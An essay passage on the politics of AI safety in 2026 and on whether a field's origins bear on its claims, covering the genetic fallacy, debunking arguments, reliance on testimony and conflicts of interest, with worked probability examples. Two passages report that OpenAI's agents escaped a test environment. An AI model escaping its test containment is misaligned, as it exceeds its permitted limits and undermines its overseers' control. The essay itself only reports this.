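Some of Trump's supporters had asked for strict rules four months before the campaign. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* describes a May 2026 letter from more than 60 of his allies, including Steve Bannon and the activist Amy Kremer. They wanted mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous systems before release, and compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation. They also objected to "unelected elites", meaning the heads of the AI companies, experimenting on the public.

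Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. The Washington Examiner reports that the group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety and that its early funding came from Open Philanthropy. So a funder that the memo's author would have recognised had helped to organise some of Trump's most loyal supporters. This funding explains how the letter came about better than why people signed it. Bannon had been attacking the AI companies since at least 2025, and he rejects most of what effective altruists believe.

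The administration's AI policy predated its account of effective altruism. In May, according to Axios, the prevailing view in the White House was already that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly and striking down most state AI laws. Trump rejected an international slowdown as soon as the companies' leaders proposed one. Forlini interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit the broader worry about AI before it could lead to legislation, which fits this order of events. No reporter cited here attributes a particular policy decision to the campaign, though Curi and Caputo wrote in the week the memo appeared, too early to see any effect on policy.

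Public concern about AI also predated the campaign. Singer cites an Ipsos poll, published in March, in which 66 per cent of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. Forlini reports a later Politico poll in which 63 per cent thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She suggests that anti-AI feeling has grown since the campaign began, but the two polls used different questions, so they cannot show a trend.

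The distrust of Amodei also predated the memo. Months earlier, some Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between him and the president. White House officials advised against it because, as one told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

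## Does a field's origin bear on whether its claims are true?

Trump's officials attacked the fear of AI by tracing it to effective altruists, and Singer defended it by tracing it to Turing. Both treated the source of an idea as a reason to reject or accept it. Judging a claim merely by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan says Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934.

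The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had personal reasons to care about the mistake of judging a theory by its origin. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, and he fled to Istanbul in 1933 after losing his post in Berlin. In a book he wrote there, he distinguished how someone arrives at a theory from whether the evidence supports it.

The same mistake can lead people to reject a true idea because the Nazis held it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recounts in a blog post for the American Philosophical Association, *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), that German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, and that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places. When other countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry reminded people of this history. The historian Robert Proctor, in *On playing the Nazi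 card*, grants that the comparison had "a certain superficial plausibility". But the evidence that smoking kills would be just as strong if the Nazi party had never existed.

Even if the Extropians had invented the whole worry about AI, whether people can control a very capable machine would still depend on how the machine works and what its operators do. The Extropians' hopes of living forever affect neither. Citing Turing in support of the worry is open to the same objection. Srinivasan observes that people instinctively feel a good pedigree reflects well on an idea, and asks why it should. In his 1950 paper, Turing also called the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming, but hardly anyone now accepts telepathy on his authority.

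Turing's 1951 talk shows that Californian futurists weren't the only people to fear losing control of machines, but it doesn't show that the fear is correct.

Matthieu Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, describes the fallacy more narrowly, as arguing from irrelevant facts about an origin. Some facts are relevant because people claim authority from them. Catholic clergy, for example, claim spiritual authority through an unbroken succession from the Apostles, so a historian who found a break would weaken that claim. The argument that AI safety deserves a hearing because it carries on the work of Turing and Wiener also relies on a historical claim, and the evidence for it is poor, since the field's founders encountered both men's work late. Wiener's argument about badly stated purposes does not depend on that history.

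An origin can also show what a practice is for. In *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, Queloz argues that a history can support a practice by tracing it to an important practical need. Safety engineers developed their methods because machines such as the Therac-25 killed people. That history is a reason to keep using the methods, as long as the need still exists. But *How Far Can Genealogies Affect the Space of Reasons* warns that it can be unclear what such a history gives people reason to do or believe. For example, the history of radiotherapy accidents supports testing AI systems in hospitals, but gives no reason to believe in an intelligence explosion.

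### When a belief would have arisen anyway

Some origins do undermine a belief. If a man decided whether AI was dangerous by flipping a coin, he would have no reason to keep his opinion once he remembered how he had formed it, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of this objection:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
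2. The process is "off track", which means that it does not track the truth.
3. The person is therefore not justified in holding the belief.

A critic of AI safety might argue that transhumanists fear superintelligence because they long for an event that will transform the world, and that they would have imagined such an event whatever the facts about AI.

The first step is usually the hard one, because the process has to explain the belief so completely that it leaves no room for good reasons. Guy Kahane, another Oxford philosopher, points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which casts no doubt on relativity. Yudkowsky might never have thought about superintelligence if he had not read Vinge as a teenager, but this explains his interest better than his conclusions. He had the same longing in 1996, when he wanted to hurry toward superintelligence,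 and in 2001, when he wanted machines to be safe, so the longing alone cannot explain why he became afraid.

People can also adopt a belief for a bad reason and find good reasons later. Kahane mentions a theory that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the theory is true, anyone who wants to reject those views still has to find a flaw in Marx's arguments.

A successful debunking argument shows that someone's belief is unjustified, not that it is false. It can also work against both sides of a dispute. An engineer who earns a large salary building AI has a motive to think it harmless, and the head of an institute that works on extinction risk has a motive to think it deadly. If motives fully explained both opinions, neither would be evidence about the danger.

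Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can do even this much against an opponent who won't give up the belief. A critic has to say how the opponent formed it, and the two will describe this differently. In her example, someone dismisses her feminism as the product of a left-wing education, and she replies that it came from reflecting on women's experiences. She thinks nobody can choose between these descriptions without first deciding whether feminism is right. Similarly, a critic may say that members of the Extropians' list picked up their fears from friends, while the members say they followed an argument. Which description seems better will depend partly on whether the argument is good.

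Upbringing, colleagues and political loyalties also influence critics' beliefs, so if such influence discredited a belief, it would discredit theirs. Srinivasan concludes that people who keep their beliefs must think themselves lucky to have had the history that led to them. This need not be arrogant. She was born after Darwin, so she knows that living things merely look designed, and she thinks the theologian William Paley, who died before Darwin was born, would have agreed if he had seen the evidence. Hinton and Bengio are a little like this imagined Paley, because new evidence changed their minds. The comparison is limited, because LeCun saw the same evidence and was not persuaded.

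### When people have to rely on testimony

Boudry thinks that a claim's origins are irrelevant only when there is strong independent evidence for it. If someone can prove that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter that he was drunk when he learned it. But if a man tells a friend that the CIA is tapping his phone, and the friend learns that the man has delusions of persecution, it is reasonable for the friend to stop believing him. The CIA could still be listening, but the man's word was the friend's only evidence.

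A field's origin matters more for some claims about AI than for others. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents escaped a test environment, and investigators can examine what happened whatever they think of effective altruism. Nobody has seen a machine far more capable than people in every field, so the claim that one would kill everybody rests on arguments and on extrapolation from weaker systems. Readers who cannot judge these arguments have to rely on people who say they can, so it matters how those people came to be alarmed.

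Suppose, for example, that a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. A group then raises the alarm, but the listener knows there was a 90 per cent chance that it would do so whether or not the danger was real.

- Real danger and an alarm: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.
- No danger and an alarm: 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.
- Chance that the danger is real, given the alarm: 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.855) = 5 per cent.

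The alarm is not evidence for or against the danger being real, although people who expose a group's motives often write as if it were evidence that the danger is imaginary.

Now suppose that an outsider raises the alarm, and that she would do so with probability 0.5 if the danger was real and 0.1 if it was not.

- Real danger and an alarm: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.
- No danger and an alarm: 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095.
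- Chance that the danger is real, given the alarm: 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.095) = about 21 per cent.

Her alarm is stronger evidence because it is five times as likely if the danger is real as it is if the danger is not. The listener would still think the danger was probably not real.

Real groups seldom fit the first case. Members of the Extropians' list disagreed about AI in 1998, so it was not certain in advance that any one of them would raise an alarm. An institute that exists to warn people about AI is a closer fit, though its members could still change their minds. If it would raise the alarm with probability 0.9 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it was not, its alarm would increase the probability that the danger was real from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

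A second outsider's alarm would raise the listener's estimate from 21 to about 57 per cent if she judged the matter separately and was just as reliable as the first. If she repeats whatever the first outsider says, the estimate stays at 21 per cent. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares people who do this to a guru's followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. By his test, a second person's agreement adds evidence if she is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

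Goldman allows that people can pass this test without discovering the idea themselves, if they hear someone's reasons, look for objections that person missed, and accept the conclusion only after answering them. Researchers who first learned of the worry from others, as Hinton and Bengio did, can count as partly independent in this way. But Hinton's and Bengio's judgments are not entirely independent of each other, because they read the same authors and watched the same systems improve.

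David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A plausible exception is a student who compares several schools of thought before choosing one. Her choice is a little evidence for that school, even if she repeats its views faithfully afterwards, but it would be much weaker evidence if she had joined the first group to offer her a grant.

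### Interests on both sides

The same arithmetic applies to people who dismiss the danger. If a company's spokesman would call the fear baseless with probability 0.9 whether or not it was, his saying so leaves the listener's estimate at 5 per cent. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of reports funded by drug companies. Some of the gap could arise because companies choose to study their most promising drugs, but a reader who knew only who funded each report would still have good reason to trust the company reports less.

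The tobacco industry is the best-known example of an industry with a financial interest in doubt. According to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, after researchers published solid evidence in 1950 that smoking is harmful, the industry almost immediately began to cast doubt on their findings and fund pseudo-studies that contradicted them. AI companies and their investors also have reasons to dismiss evidence that would lead to expensive rules, as does a government that wants to win a race with China and fears being slowed down. These motives do not make them wrong, and the comparison with tobacco is unfair to them in one respect, because the evidence that smoking kills came from actual patients and there is no comparable evidence that AI could cause extinction.

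Nick Clegg and Timnit Gebru show why it helps to compare interests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes both as critics of the attention that extinction receives. Clegg was then in charge of global affairs at Meta, which could expect strict rules on advanced AI to cost it money. Gebru wants strict rules on AI companies. Her doubts about extinction count for more than his because they do not serve those companies in the same way. She has interests too, since attention and money spent on extinction could go to the harms she studies.

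Warnings from AI companies are harder to interpret. An executive who says his own product could kill people appears to be speaking against his interest, which normally makes testimony more credible. But he may also want to make the product sound powerful or, as Andreessen alleged, to keep out competitors. Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who moved from praising AI's potential to warning about it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many other signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, including academics and civil society groups, did not share those possible interests.

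Risto Uuk, who co-wrote this reply, works at the Future of Life Institute. Readers should know this, but it matters less here than it would for an unsupported opinion, because the paper states its premises and anyone can check them.

### What a field studies and whom it hears

Origins can also affect which questions researchers ask. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* examines the American government's 1971 programme against tooth decay, which looked for ways to reduce the harm sugar does to teeth. The sugar industry had been funding research that supported its position since 1943. In the same period, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its search for a safer cigarette. Such research could produce only true results and still neglect a simpler question, such as how to persuade people to eat less sugar or stop smoking.

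A company that pays for AI safety research may prefer problems whose solutions make its products easier to sell, and donors who worry about extinction may prefer problems that would matter if machines became superhuman. These preferences don't make the findings false, but they do make a lack of research on some harm poor evidence that the harm is small. Goldman notes that a field which excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather relevant evidence or to see its importance. For example, most safety researchers did not ask whether safety training harmed speakers of African American English, and the researchers who did ask found that it had.

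Selection also affects how strongly agreement within a field supports a claim. Philosophers largely agree that Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Kahane reports a suggestion that they agree partly because undergraduates who find it unconvincing seldom become philosophers. Likewise, students who find the arguments about superintelligence unconvincing are unlikely to take jobs in AI safety, and people who find them very convincing may refuse to build AI. Surveys of people who work in AI safety or people who build AI would then overstate how persuasive each group's view is.

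### Danger, trust and policy

People arguing about the origins of AI safety often conflate three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the people warning about it are trustworthy, and whether their policies are good. A person can answer yes to one and no to another. Bannon fears superintelligence and distrusts most of the people building it. Newsom vetoed a safety bill without denying that AI could be dangerous. Someone who thinks superhuman machines are impossible could still want companies to report serious accidents.

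How dangerous AI is depends on the machines and how people use them, so the movement's history matters to that question only by affecting how much weight its members' testimony deserves. Whether those members are trustworthy depends much more on history, including who paid whom and whether people admitted their mistakes. Goldman thinks past performance may be the best evidence outsiders have for judging experts. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. The people who warned about AI have a mixed record. The dates Good and Yudkowsky gave for superhuman machines have passed, but writers in the same circles described, years in advance, the kind of escape OpenAI's agents later made.

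Srinivasan thinks that, besides testing beliefs, histories of ideas can show what an idea does and whose power it helps entrench. These are useful questions to ask about AI policy. A warning about extinction could be true and still help a large company obtain licensing rules that small competitors cannot afford. The claim that the danger is a hoax helps companies that want no rules, whether or not it is true.

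The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is also about the effects of that talk. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as a claim that such talk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy discussions, and turns politicians' attention to future systems. They find no evidence that it caused the surge in investment in generative AI, which grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if the complaint were entirely correct, it would be a reason to talk about AI differently, but it would not make extinction any less likely.

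A real danger does not justify every policy people propose in response, such as Yudkowsky's 1999 plan to prevent a nanotechnological war by hurrying to build a superintelligence.
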